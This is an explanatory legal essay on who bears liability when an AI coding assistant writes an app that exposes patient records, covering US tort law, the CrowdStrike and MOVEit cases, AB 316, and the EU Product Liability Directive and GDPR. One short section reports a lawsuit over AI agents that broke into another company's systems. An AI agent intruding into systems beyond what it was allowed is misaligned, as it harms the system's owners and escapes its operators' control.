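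On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, a Reuters story reprinted by KSL, reports that Delta put the cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel. *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (Associated Press, 2024) reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company's liability should be under $10 million. If he is right, Delta can recover less than 2% of the $500 million net loss it claims.

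Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. It alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on even one computer, and that CrowdStrike had forced the update onto Delta's machines although Delta had not enabled automatic updates (Delta Air Lines, 2024). CrowdStrike sued the same day, asking a federal court to declare that the contract's limits applied and that it had not been grossly negligent (Ocampo, 2024, *CrowdStrike-Delta lessons for third-party risk management*).

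CrowdStrike then asked the Georgia court to dismiss Delta's case. According to NBC Philadelphia, the company argued that Delta was trying to get around the contract by presenting a contract dispute as other legal wrongs. CrowdStrike relied on the economic loss rule, which often bars negligence claims for purely financial loss.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed part of the case to continue. Delta may pursue claims of gross negligence and of computer trespass over the unwanted update. On gross negligence, the judge pointed to the allegation about testing and to a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* describes the fraud claim as dismissed, while the Reuters story says that a narrower version survived.

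The judge was less receptive to Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. She called the two companies "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed to avoid the rule, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Few small deployers fit that description, but they have less power to change a vendor's terms.

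At that stage the judge had to assume that Delta's allegations were true, so the ruling is not a finding that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. CrowdStrike denies gross negligence and wilful misconduct, as TechTarget reports, and its lawyer expects the cap to hold. In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said that discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence, was continuing.

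Despite the cap, the outage has cost CrowdStrike about $196 million after insurance, not counting any judgment for Delta. The company recorded $60.1 million in related expenses in its financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. It recorded another $18.1 million in the next quarter.

A firm suing the vendor of a coding assistant would probably find gross negligence harder to prove than Delta will against CrowdStrike. A single test might have caught CrowdStrike's error because the same faulty update went to millions of machines, but a coding assistant writes different code for each customer. A vendor that tests its models and offers a security scan has also taken some care. The booking firm would have a stronger case if internal messages showed that the vendor knew its assistant regularly left patient data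 open and chose to do nothing.

The result may also depend on which state's law governs the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic chose California law in their standard terms. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but companies may still limit liability for an ordinary breach of contract. A careless omission by an assistant would seldom amount to wilful injury by its vendor.

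### What the booking firm could recover

If the firm had paid $20 a month for six months under terms like Anthropic's consumer terms, it could recover at most $120, because the cap is the greater of $100 and the fees paid. Notifying the 40,000 patients would cost $40,000 even at $1 each. Business terms often set the cap at the past year's fees, which would be $6,000 for five programmers on a plan costing $100 a month each.

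The firm might recover even less, because the vendor could argue that the notices, the lost subscriptions and the clinics' claims are indirect losses, which the contract excludes. The firm might then get back only what it had paid for the tool.

If the firm promised the clinics that the records would be secure and did not cap its liability, it could owe their full losses while recovering almost nothing from the vendor. It could cap its liability to the clinics, but they would then bear more of the loss. Morgan Lewis's proposal that each party bear the risks it controls is useful to companies that can negotiate, but a small firm that buys a monthly plan online has to accept the vendor's terms or choose another tool.

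None of these caps or disclaimers binds the patients, because they never agreed to the tool vendor's terms. European Union product liability rules also forbid companies to exclude their liability to injured people. But the patients still need a legal ground for suing a company they never dealt with. Airline passengers who had not signed CrowdStrike's contract sued it for negligence, and a federal judge dismissed their case in June 2025, ruling that a statute on airline deregulation displaced their claims. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in May 2026.

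That statute would not affect the patients. If they won against the tool vendor, the vendor could use an indemnity like Replit's to demand the money back from the booking firm. The firm might well be unable to pay for a breach of 40,000 records, in which case the vendor would bear the loss.

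## Whom can victims sue under United States law?

Negligence is the most promising claim for the patients in the clinic example. They would have a fairly good case against the booking firm, and perhaps the clinics, but a much harder one against the tool vendor. In the closest precedent, the litigation over the file-transfer program MOVEit, a federal judge let victims sue a software maker they had no contract with. That case has not reached trial, and the settlements so far have come from organisations that held or handled the data.

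### The MOVEit litigation

Organisations use Progress Software's MOVEit Transfer to send large or sensitive files. In May 2023, a criminal group called Cl0p exploited an SQL injection vulnerability in the program and copied files from customers' systems. The thefts affected more than 2,000 organisations and tens of millions of people. Many of these people had never heard of Progress, because their bank or pension fund had passed their data to a contractor that used MOVEit. The program is older than today's coding assistants, but its victims had the same problem the patients would have, since they were strangers to the company behind the faulty code.

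Victims sued Progress and more than 100 businesses, healthcare providers and government agencies. Judge Allison Burroughs in Massachusetts is handling the federal cases together and ruling first on a set of test cases, known as bellwethers. In July 2025, she allowed negligence and several other claims to proceed against Progress and four groups of companies that used the program, according to Law360's *IN RE: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*. The two sides then began exchanging evidence, according to *Court Responds to Defendants' Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), a notice from Hagens Berman, one of the victims' law firms.

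Progress and other defendants asked the judge to reconsider, and in January 2026 she dismissed more of the case. By the middle of 2026 she had dismissed 23 of the 33 bellwether claims wholly or in part, according to Progress Software (2026). She set a deadline of 29 September 2026 for gathering evidence. Arguments over whether victims can sue as a group (class certification) were due to run from late August into the last quarter of the year. Progress did not expect the litigation to end within the following twelve months.

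These rulings decide only whether the victims have described a valid claim, and they do not bind judges elsewhere. They still help the patients, because many claims against software makers fail before anyone has to hand over internal documents.

### Standing

A federal court will hear a claim only from someone with standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself to support a claim for damages. This is a problem for data breach victims, who may suffer no other harm for months or years.

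Appeals courts have since found ways around it. In *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023), thieves had taken patients' names and Social Security numbers from a pharmacy. Someone had used one patient's details to file a false tax return, which was plainly an injury. The other patient could not point to any misuse, but the court accepted a real risk of misuse combined with the time she had spent protecting herself. It found the risk real partly because the thieves had deliberately targeted the data and already misused some of it, and because the data was sensitive. Judge Burroughs, who has to follow that appeals court, refused in December 2024 to dismiss the MOVEit cases for lack of standing.

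The patients in the clinic example could rely on the same reasoning, because an attacker deliberately took their medical records. They could also argue that the loss of privacy is itself an injury, since courts have long allowed people to sue over the publication of private facts. But if a security researcher were the only person known to have accessed the table, as in the Moltbook case, a federal court would probably dismiss their claim. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are less strict.

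### A duty to strangers

Manufacturers once owed a duty of care mainly to people who bought directly from them. New York's highest court rejected that limit in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), after a wheel collapsed on a car that the injured driver had bought from a dealer. The court held that Buick also owed a duty of care to the people who would foreseeably use its cars. The case concerned physical danger, and courts disagree about how far its reasoning extends to personal data.

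In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an organisation that collects personal and financial information and stores it on a system connected to the internet must take reasonable care to protect it. Thieves had stolen information from the computers of UPMC, a hospital group, which had required its employees to supply it. A year later, in *Department of Labor v. McConnell*, Georgia's Supreme Court declined to recognise a general duty to protect personal information, in a case where a Georgia official had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet containing the details of more than 4,000 people. The patients' chances would therefore depend partly on where they lived.

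The company in *Dittman* held the data itself. In 2020, a federal judge in Maryland extended the duty to a supplier, Accenture, which managed the security of a hotel reservation database from which attackers took guest records over several years. Accenture argued that it owed its duties to the hotel company that had hired it, not to the guests. The judge rejected that argument and allowed negligence claims against Accenture to proceed, because a company in that role could foresee who would suffer if it did the work badly.

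The MOVEit ruling of July 2025 goes further, because the negligence claim against Progress survived at that stage even though Progress supplied a program and did not run most of its customers' systems. Progress describes the breached systems as "customer-controlled".

In the clinic example, the booking firm is most like Progress, because it supplied the faulty program and knew that the program would hold medical records. The tool vendor is one step further removed. It sold a general-purpose tool that writes menus and games as well as patient databases, and it may have learned about the clinics only through a prompt that no employee read. The patients would answer that the vendor's assistant had read the prompt and built the database for the clinics. A court might accept this argument more readily if the vendor also hosted the app, because the vendor would then be storing the records, as Accenture's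 client did.

### The economic loss rule

The economic loss rule, which CrowdStrike raised as a defence against Delta, is also an obstacle for victims of a breach, because their losses are often purely financial. Between a buyer and a seller, the rule stops the buyer from suing in negligence to avoid the contract's terms. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines on four oil tankers broke down and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court held that the companies chartering the ships could not sue the manufacturer in negligence or strict product liability, because a product's failure to work properly is a matter for warranty law.

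Between strangers, the rule has a different purpose, which is to keep liability from becoming unlimited when a single error causes small financial losses to an enormous number of people. After thieves stole card data from the retailer TJX, banks sued for negligence to recover the cost of fraudulent purchases and replacement cards. In 2009, the appeals court that covers Massachusetts agreed that the rule barred the claim.

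The rule has several exceptions, which vary by state:

- The defendant owed a duty that exists independently of any contract. The *Dittman* court used this exception to allow the employees' claim for financial loss.
- The parties had a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), California's Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a building contractor over business it lost when the contractor was slow to finish work for the restaurant's landlord.
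- The claimant suffered an injury or damage to other property, in which case the loss is not purely financial.
- A statute gives victims their own right to sue.

Some negligence claims against Progress went ahead in July 2025 despite the economic loss rule. The patients could use the first exception against the booking firm. They could also argue that a loss of medical privacy is not mainly financial. If the attacker deleted their photographs, they could argue that he destroyed their property, but courts disagree about whether electronic files count as property.

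The booking firm would have more trouble with the rule in its own claim against the tool vendor, because their contract divides the risk between them and the firm's losses are almost all financial.

### Reasonable care when testing is cheap

A court deciding whether a defendant took reasonable care usually looks at what similar companies do, but following common practice is not a complete defence. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, and very few tugs on that coast did. Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners responsible anyway, because reliable sets were available at small cost. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

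The patients' lawyers could make a similar argument about AI security testing. Before publishing the app, the booking firm could have asked a second assistant to attack a copy of it, or to try reading the database as a stranger would. Five years ago, the firm might have had to hire a specialist for that. If the check now costs a few dollars, a court could find the firm careless for skipping it, even if most small firms do the same.

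The argument is weaker where the tests are unreliable, or where reviewing the results costs far more than producing them, as in Haynes's estimate. But this defence would be weak for the missing access rule, because the firm could have found the flaw by logging in as one patient and trying to open another's file.

The booking firm could not defend itself by saying that its owner had never learned to program. Courts generally hold beginners to the ordinary standard of care, and someone who takes on work that requires special skill may have to meet the standard of people who have that skill.

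A court should judge the firm by what was reasonable at the time, not by tools that appeared after the breach. But the firm's duty continued after publication because it kept the app running for months. If a cheap and effective test became available during those months, the patients could argue that the firm should have run it.

Victims could use the same reasoning against the tool vendor. If the vendor knew of an easy improvement, such as the extra sentence that Wu and colleagues tested, and left it out, it would have to explain why, perhaps by showing that the change slowed the assistant or caused other errors.

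### The attacker's role and the size of the loss

A defendant will argue that the attacker caused the harm, but it may still be liable. A criminal act can break the chain of causation if nobody could have expected it. Intrusions are foreseeable, however, since access rules exist to keep intruders out. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, says that a third party's act does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The *Dittman* court took a similar view of the theft from UPMC.

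The booking firm's conduct may give the tool vendor a stronger defense than the attacker's conduct does. If the assistant had warned that the table was public and the firm had published the app anyway, the vendor would argue that the firm's decision, rather than the assistant's omission, caused the breach. If the firm had only failed to test the app, a court would be more likely to divide the blame between the firm and the vendor.

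Victims must also prove what they lost, which has limited several cases more than the dispute over duty has. Someone whose data has leaked in five breaches may be unable to show which one led to a fraudulent loan. In litigation against Accellion, another maker of file-transfer software, a federal judge in California certified a class only for nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a wrong without compensating for it. The victims offered a new damages expert, but the judge refused to expand the class, according to Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit*. Class members would have to prove any larger loss individually, which is rarely worth a lawyer's time.

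Settlements are large in total but small per person. The last column of the table shows the amount divided by the number of people, before lawyers' fees. People who file claims may receive more, because many never file.

| Paying company | Settlement | People affected | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America and EY (MOVEit) | $2.5 million | Nearly 200,000 | About $12.50 |
| Nuance Communications (MOVEit) | $8.5 million | More than 1 million patients | Less than $8.50 |
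| Conduent (separate breach) | $80 million, proposed | About 62 million | About $1.30 |

The Conduent figures come from Law360's *Conduent Inks $80M Breach Deal With 62M Class Members*, and the others come from Law360's record of the MOVEit case. At $10 each, the 40,000 patients would receive $400,000 in total, which could bankrupt the booking firm but would be trivial for a large tool vendor.

The company that victims know usually pays, even when someone else wrote the faulty code. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Approves $117.5 Million Settlement in 'Complex' Comcast Data Breach Case*, reports one of the largest settlements of this kind, reached after intruders entered Comcast's systems through a flaw in Citrix software.

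State statutes can change these sums. California's medical privacy law lets a patient claim $1,000 for a negligent release of medical information without proving any loss. If the clinics were in California, 40,000 patients could in theory claim a total of $40 million. However, a California appeals court has required proof that an unauthorised person viewed the records, and patients might find this difficult to prove even though the attacker downloaded them. The law was written for healthcare providers, but it also covers some businesses whose software stores medical information for patients, so it may cover the booking firm. It is unlikely to cover the vendor of a tool that only wrote the code.

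### Is a coding assistant a product?

Under strict product liability, the patients would not have to prove a lack of reasonable care. But they would first have to persuade a court that the coding assistant, or the code it wrote, is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines products mainly as tangible goods, but other things can qualify if people distribute and use them in a similar way.

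*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) supports arguments both for and against treating software as a product. Two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

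Recent rulings have moved towards treating at least some software as a product. In 2023, in litigation over teenagers' use of social media, a federal judge in California considered each feature separately instead of deciding whether the platforms as a whole were products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a judge applied product liability to an AI system. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge held that the app was a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in its design, rather than from ideas expressed in the conversations. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal could test that ruling.

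A federal appeals court went the other way in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020). A mother blamed her son's murder on software that New Jersey judges used to decide whom to release before trial. The court held that the software was not a product under the state's product liability statute because it was not a tangible good and its output resembled information and guidance.

A tool vendor could argue that its assistant resembles the software in *Rodgers*, because it proposes code that the user is free to reject. It could also argue that it writes different code for each customer on request, which is more like a programmer's service than a mass-produced good. The patients would reply that the vendor sells the same assistant to everyone, and that code differs from advice because a computer carries it out. Their reply is more convincing for an agent that builds and publishes an app than for a tool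 that completes a line of code. The approach in the social media case would also help them challenge default settings, because a setting that makes every new app public is a feature of the vendor's product, whoever wrote the rest of the code.

Even then, the patients would have to show a defect. If they claim the design was faulty, many states require them to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A test is good evidence of an alternative if it shows that the same model writes safer code after a small change to its instructions. A single bad output is weaker evidence, because the vendor can argue that no available model writes secure code every time.

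The more serious obstacle is the kind of harm. Garcia's son had died, but most breaches cause financial loss or a loss of privacy. *East River* applied the economic loss rule to strict liability as well as negligence, so establishing that a coding assistant is a product would help most in unusual cases, such as when an attacker alters a patient's medication record and the patient takes the wrong dose.

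### AB 316 and proposals in Congress

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system, which in the clinic example means the model developer, the tool vendor and the booking firm.

Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The law does not create a new right to sue or make anyone strictly liable. The tool vendor could not defend itself by saying that the assistant decided to leave out the rule, but it could still argue that the booking firm should have tested the app. Since few defendants would rely only on the argument that the law bars, AB 316 may change the outcome of only a few cases about insecure code.

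Two bills in Congress would have larger effects. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. It would also restrict contract terms that waive a deployer's rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which could undermine the liability caps that coding-assistant vendors rely on. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from liability if they publish certain information about their models. This protection would apply when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in serving clients, so it would probably not apply in the booking firm's case, because the owner has no professional licence.

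Both proposals will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Regulators

Regulators do not have to prove standing or put a figure on each victim's loss. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) that this power covers careless data security. The FTC has used it in many orders. The booking firm would be an obvious target if it had promised clinics that their records were secure. So would a tool vendor that advertised secure apps while knowing that its assistant often left databases open.

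HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires clinics to protect electronic patient data and assess the risks to it. Companies that handle the data for clinics, such as the booking firm, have direct duties too. The Department of Health and Human Services can fine both. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself, but in some states they can cite its rules in a lawsuit as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

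State attorneys general can enforce HIPAA as well as their own consumer laws. Connecticut, Michigan and New Jersey obtained a settlement of up to $10 million from companies they said had failed to protect the medical data of 13.3 million people, according to Law360's *Medical IT Co. Makes Data Breach Deal With Conn., Mich., NJ*. The settlement comes to at most 75 cents per person.

Progress Software has fared better with regulators than with private claimants. It reported that, by mid-2026, several authorities had formally closed their inquiries into the MOVEit breach and none had taken enforcement action. One reason may be that most of the laws involved concern the holders of personal data.

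### The suit over OpenAI's agents

A public interest group filed a suit in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The court may have to decide whether a developer is responsible for actions that none of its employees ordered, and how AB 316 works in practice. A ruling on what OpenAI could have foreseen would be useful to anyone suing a tool vendor over an assistant's unexpected behaviour.

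But the facts are quite different from the clinic example. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no customer could share the blame for failing to check their work. The agents also entered someone else's systems, which is a recognised wrong in its own right, whereas the booking firm's assistant only omitted a rule. And since the group wants an order to prevent further hacking, the court could decide the case without ruling on compensation for stolen data.

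### Whom the patients would sue

The patients' lawyers would probably start with the booking firm, because its duty and carelessness are easiest to prove. They would add the clinics, which collected the records and are more likely to have money or insurance. The clinics could say that they reasonably relied on a supplier. The patients would ask whether the clinics had checked anything about that supplier, such as whether anyone had tested the app. The firm and the clinics might also point to terms of use that send disputes to arbitration or forbid class actions. In 2025, a federal appeals court undid the guests' class action against Marriott because they had waived the right to sue as a group.

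A claim against the tool vendor makes sense mainly if the other defendants cannot pay. It would be strongest if the vendor had hosted the app, chosen unsafe defaults or told the firm that the app was ready for patients. It would be weak if the tool had only suggested code to a professional programmer.

A separate model developer is even harder to hold liable. Courts usually hold the supplier of a component liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in designing the finished product. A developer that sells access to a general model and has no role in the vendor's assistant could argue that neither condition applies. The patients would have to argue that the model's tendency to omit access rules was itself a defect.

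If several defendants are liable and one cannot pay, state law determines who bears its share. In some states each defendant pays only its own share, so if a jury put 80% of the blame on a bankrupt booking firm and 20% on the tool vendor, the patients would recover a fifth of their loss. In states with joint and several liability, they could collect the whole amount from the vendor. California applies that rule to financial losses but not to distress, which would be most of the harm for many of the patients.

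## What does European Union law change from 9 December 2026?

If the clinic breach happened in the European Union, the patients' rights would depend largely on what the attacker did with their data. If he deleted their private files, the new Product Liability Directive would let them claim without proving that anyone was careless, possibly even against the tool vendor. If he only copied their records, the Directive would help them little, and they would need Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers the clinics and the booking firm but not a vendor that never handled the data.

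*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. Its articles contain the rules, and the numbered recitals before them explain the rules' purpose. Recitals don't bind courts, but judges use them to interpret the articles. No court has yet applied the new rules to a coding assistant, so parts of what follows are interpretation.

### Software as a product

Article 4 lists software as a product, whereas American courts have not settled whether it is one. Recital 13 mentions applications and AI systems, and includes software that customers use over the internet. The booking app and the coding assistant are therefore both products, and the companies that develop them are manufacturers. Software on a free plan is also covered if a company offers it as part of its business.

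A company is also a manufacturer if it sells someone else's product under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents and concludes that a firm selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. For the same reason, the booking firm could not escape liability by saying an assistant wrote its app.

Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a free login library is not liable for its flaws, but a firm that builds the library into a commercial app is. It is less clear how the exemption applies to an AI model that a company gives away to attract customers to its paid services.

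### When poor security is a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and the cybersecurity requirements that apply. According to Recital 32, a vulnerability can make a product defective. The booking app would almost certainly be defective, because patients are entitled to expect that strangers cannot delete their files.

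The coding assistant is a harder case. The test is what the public at large may expect, and a vendor would argue that everyone knows AI makes mistakes and that its terms tell users to check the code. The patients could reply that, under recital 31 of the Directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse. If a vendor advertises that anyone can build an app by describing it, it can foresee that some customers will publish code they have not read.

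The patients could not rely on test scores alone. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so an assistant is not defective merely because it scores below Fable 5.1 on SusVibes.

Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If judges applied that to software, a ruling against one version of an assistant could help others harmed by apps that version wrote. The vendor would object that an assistant, unlike a batch of identical pacemakers, may omit an access rule in one app and include it in the next.

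### Evidence

A claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The defect in the booking app is easy to prove, because an expert can see in the database settings that the rule is missing. Proving a defect in the assistant is much harder, because the vendor holds the test results and the records of what the assistant did.

Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The patients could ask for the booking firm's prompts and the vendor's internal security tests. The court must keep the request proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the defendant to compile new documents from its records. Such duties are much more familiar in the United States than in parts of Europe. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states,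 notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond its current rules. A defendant that shows it needs evidence to counter the claim can likewise obtain it from the claimant. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so patients who sued only the booking firm would need national rules to obtain anything from the vendor.

Article 10 also requires courts to presume that a product is defective in these situations:

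- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, which could include requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU regulation on the security of digital products.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

If the damage is typical of a proven defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. Defendants can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

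### Defences and shared liability

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. In Europe, this largely removes an argument that defendants can make in American courts, that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. The same rule would seem to prevent a liable tool vendor from paying the patients less because the booking firm failed to test its app. The patients' own carelessness could reduce their compensation, but they had no way to inspect or update the app.

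If several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets a patient collect the full amount from any of them. The booking firm's bankruptcy would therefore not cost the patients most of their compensation, as it could in some American states. Article 15 also forbids companies to limit their liability to an injured person by contract, so a cap like the $100 in Anthropic's consumer terms would not affect a patient's claim.

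The cap could still matter between the companies. The Directive lets a company that has compensated a victim seek reimbursement from others that are liable, but leaves the details to national law. It also allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software maker whose component it uses. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported in August 2026 that the German and Slovak bills omitted this provision. The German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. OpenAI is too big to use the small-company rule, but it could rely on any limits that national contract law permits. German courts also review standard terms between businesses for fairness.

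A manufacturer can normally avoid liability if the defect arose after it released the product. It cannot use that defence for software it still controls, including where it failed to supply a necessary security update. The booking firm runs the app itself, so it would be responsible for failing to fix a newly discovered flaw, even if the app had been safe at launch.

Manufacturers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so it doesn't matter what the owner of the booking firm knew. Missing access rules in AI-built apps have been in a public catalogue since 2025, so the defence would fail. It would also fail for a tool vendor who argued that nobody knows how to train a model that never omits an access rule, because the defence covers only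 defects that nobody could discover. Finland does not allow the defence at all, according to Reed Smith.

### The harm that counts

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the Directive, so the clinics could not use it to recover lost business. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. Removing the previous €500 threshold for property damage helps people with small losses (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The table applies these rules to some possible results of the clinic breach.

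| Result of the breach | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The attacker changes a medication record and the patient takes the wrong dose | Yes, as personal injury |
| The attacker deletes a patient's only copy of her private photographs | Yes, as destroyed data |
| The attacker deletes photographs that the patient can download again for free | Usually not, because she has no material loss |
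| A criminal uses copied records to take out a loan in a patient's name | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A patient is upset that strangers have read her records | No, because it is an invasion of privacy |
| A clinic loses its appointment calendar | No, because the clinic is a business and used the data professionally |

A patient who became ill after a leak might still have a claim. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, and recital 24 excludes privacy infringements only "by themselves". If a doctor diagnosed depression and attributed it to the publication of her records, she could argue that the damage was the illness rather than the leak. The booking firm would answer that recital 20 leaves leaks to data protection law. The patient has the better argument on the wording, but a court could disagree.

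The exclusion of professional data could block claims even when files are destroyed. Recital 22 excludes data that people use professionally, even if they also use it privately. A patient may keep a symptom diary for herself that her doctor also reads before each appointment. The Directive does not specify whose use matters. Counting only the patient's own use would better fit its aim of protecting individuals. If the doctor's use counted too, patients could lose their claims for the files that mattered most to their treatment.

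### Is AI-generated code a component?

To claim against the tool vendor for the deleted files, the patients would have to link their loss to something the vendor made. They could argue that the generated code is a component of the booking app. Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and a component need not be physical.

Recital 13 is the main obstacle. Under it, information such as the content of media files and e-books or "the mere source code of software" is not a product. An assistant's output is usually source code, so the vendor could say that it supplied text, which the booking firm turned into a product. The vendor could also cite the EU Court of Justice's 2021 *Krone* ruling under the old law. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and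 one who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

The patients could reply that the attacker exploited a running program, not a text. Recital 13 describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", and the word "mere" suggests that the exclusion is for code that people only read or share. On this interpretation, the generated code became part of a product when the firm put it into the app.

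It would still be unclear who made the component. The vendor would compare its assistant to a saw, whose manufacturer is not responsible for every table a carpenter builds. The comparison is weak for an agent that built the app and put it online, because the vendor then delivered working software and the firm may never have seen the source code.

A vendor that hosts the app would be easier to hold liable. The Directive treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without that service and the product's manufacturer agreed to the connection. The booking app could not show appointments without its database, so a hosted database would probably count as a component. The patients would have to prove that the hosting service was itself defective, perhaps because it left new tables open by default.

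The patients could also sue over the assistant itself, which would avoid the argument about components and wouldn't depend on whether source code is a product. The Directive protects anyone harmed by a defective product, not just the customer who bought it. The patients would have to show that the assistant as a whole was less safe than the public may expect, and that it caused their loss even though the booking firm decided to publish the app. If the fault lay in the underlying model and a separate company developed it, they could bring a similar claim against that company, because the model is a component of the assistant.

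### Can a prompt excuse the vendor?

Article 11(1)(f) gives component makers an additional defence if the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from its manufacturer. A bolt maker, for example, could show that the customer had specified steel that was too weak. A prompt is an instruction in the everyday sense, so the vendor of a coding assistant could try the same defence.

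The result should depend on what the prompt asked for. If the booking firm had told the assistant to let everyone read and change the patient table, the vendor would have a strong defence. If the firm had asked only for a calendar and file storage, the vendor would have to prove that the missing rule came from instructions that never mentioned it. A prompt to "skip the login for now" while the firm tried out the design might fall between these cases, because the firm would have asked for an insecure version, but not for one to give to patients.

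The vendor could cite Wu and colleagues, who found that several models produced safer output when asked for secure code. This suggests that the user's instructions matter. The patients seem to have the better argument, because the vendor could have built that request into its assistant, and a supplier that fills in whatever the customer left out is making its own design choices.

The vendor could instead blame the app's design. This argument would be stronger if the firm, rather than the assistant, had decided to let visitors' browsers query the database directly. Only component makers can use either version of the defence, so neither would help a vendor that the patients had sued over the assistant itself.

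### If the attacker copies the records

The patients could not use the Directive for an ordinary leak, but Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation when a violation of the regulation causes them financial or emotional harm. They can claim against the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or the processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. In the clinic example, the clinics would normally be controllers and the booking firm a processor. Both must protect the records with security appropriate to the risk.

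The Court of Justice made such claims easier in 2023, in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that the controller must prove its security was adequate, although a successful attack does not by itself prove that it was inadequate. The controller is not excused merely because criminals stole the data. The court also held that a person's fear of future misuse can count as damage, although national courts must check that the fear is well founded. The clinics would find it very hard to defend an app that let strangers read every patient's records.

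In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in a case about personal data that outsiders had collected from Facebook. It held that losing control of one's data is itself damage, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate in that case. At that rate, 40,000 patients could claim €4 million in total, compared with $400,000 at the $10 each that is typical of the American settlements. A court might award more for medical records, but it has to assess each person's harm, and many patients would never claim.

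If both the clinics and the booking firm are responsible, each patient can collect the full amount from either, as under the Directive. The tool vendor is not a controller or processor if it never handles the patients' data. The GDPR encourages software makers to consider data protection in their designs, but does not make them pay if they don't. But a vendor that hosts the database has its own duty to secure the records, because it stores them.

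### If the attacker deletes the files

Destroying personal data is also a data breach under the GDPR, so patients who lost their files could use both laws. The Directive expressly leaves data protection claims intact. Under the Directive, the patients would not have to argue about whether the booking firm's security measures were reasonable. They might also have a claim against the tool vendor, even if the vendor had never stored the files.

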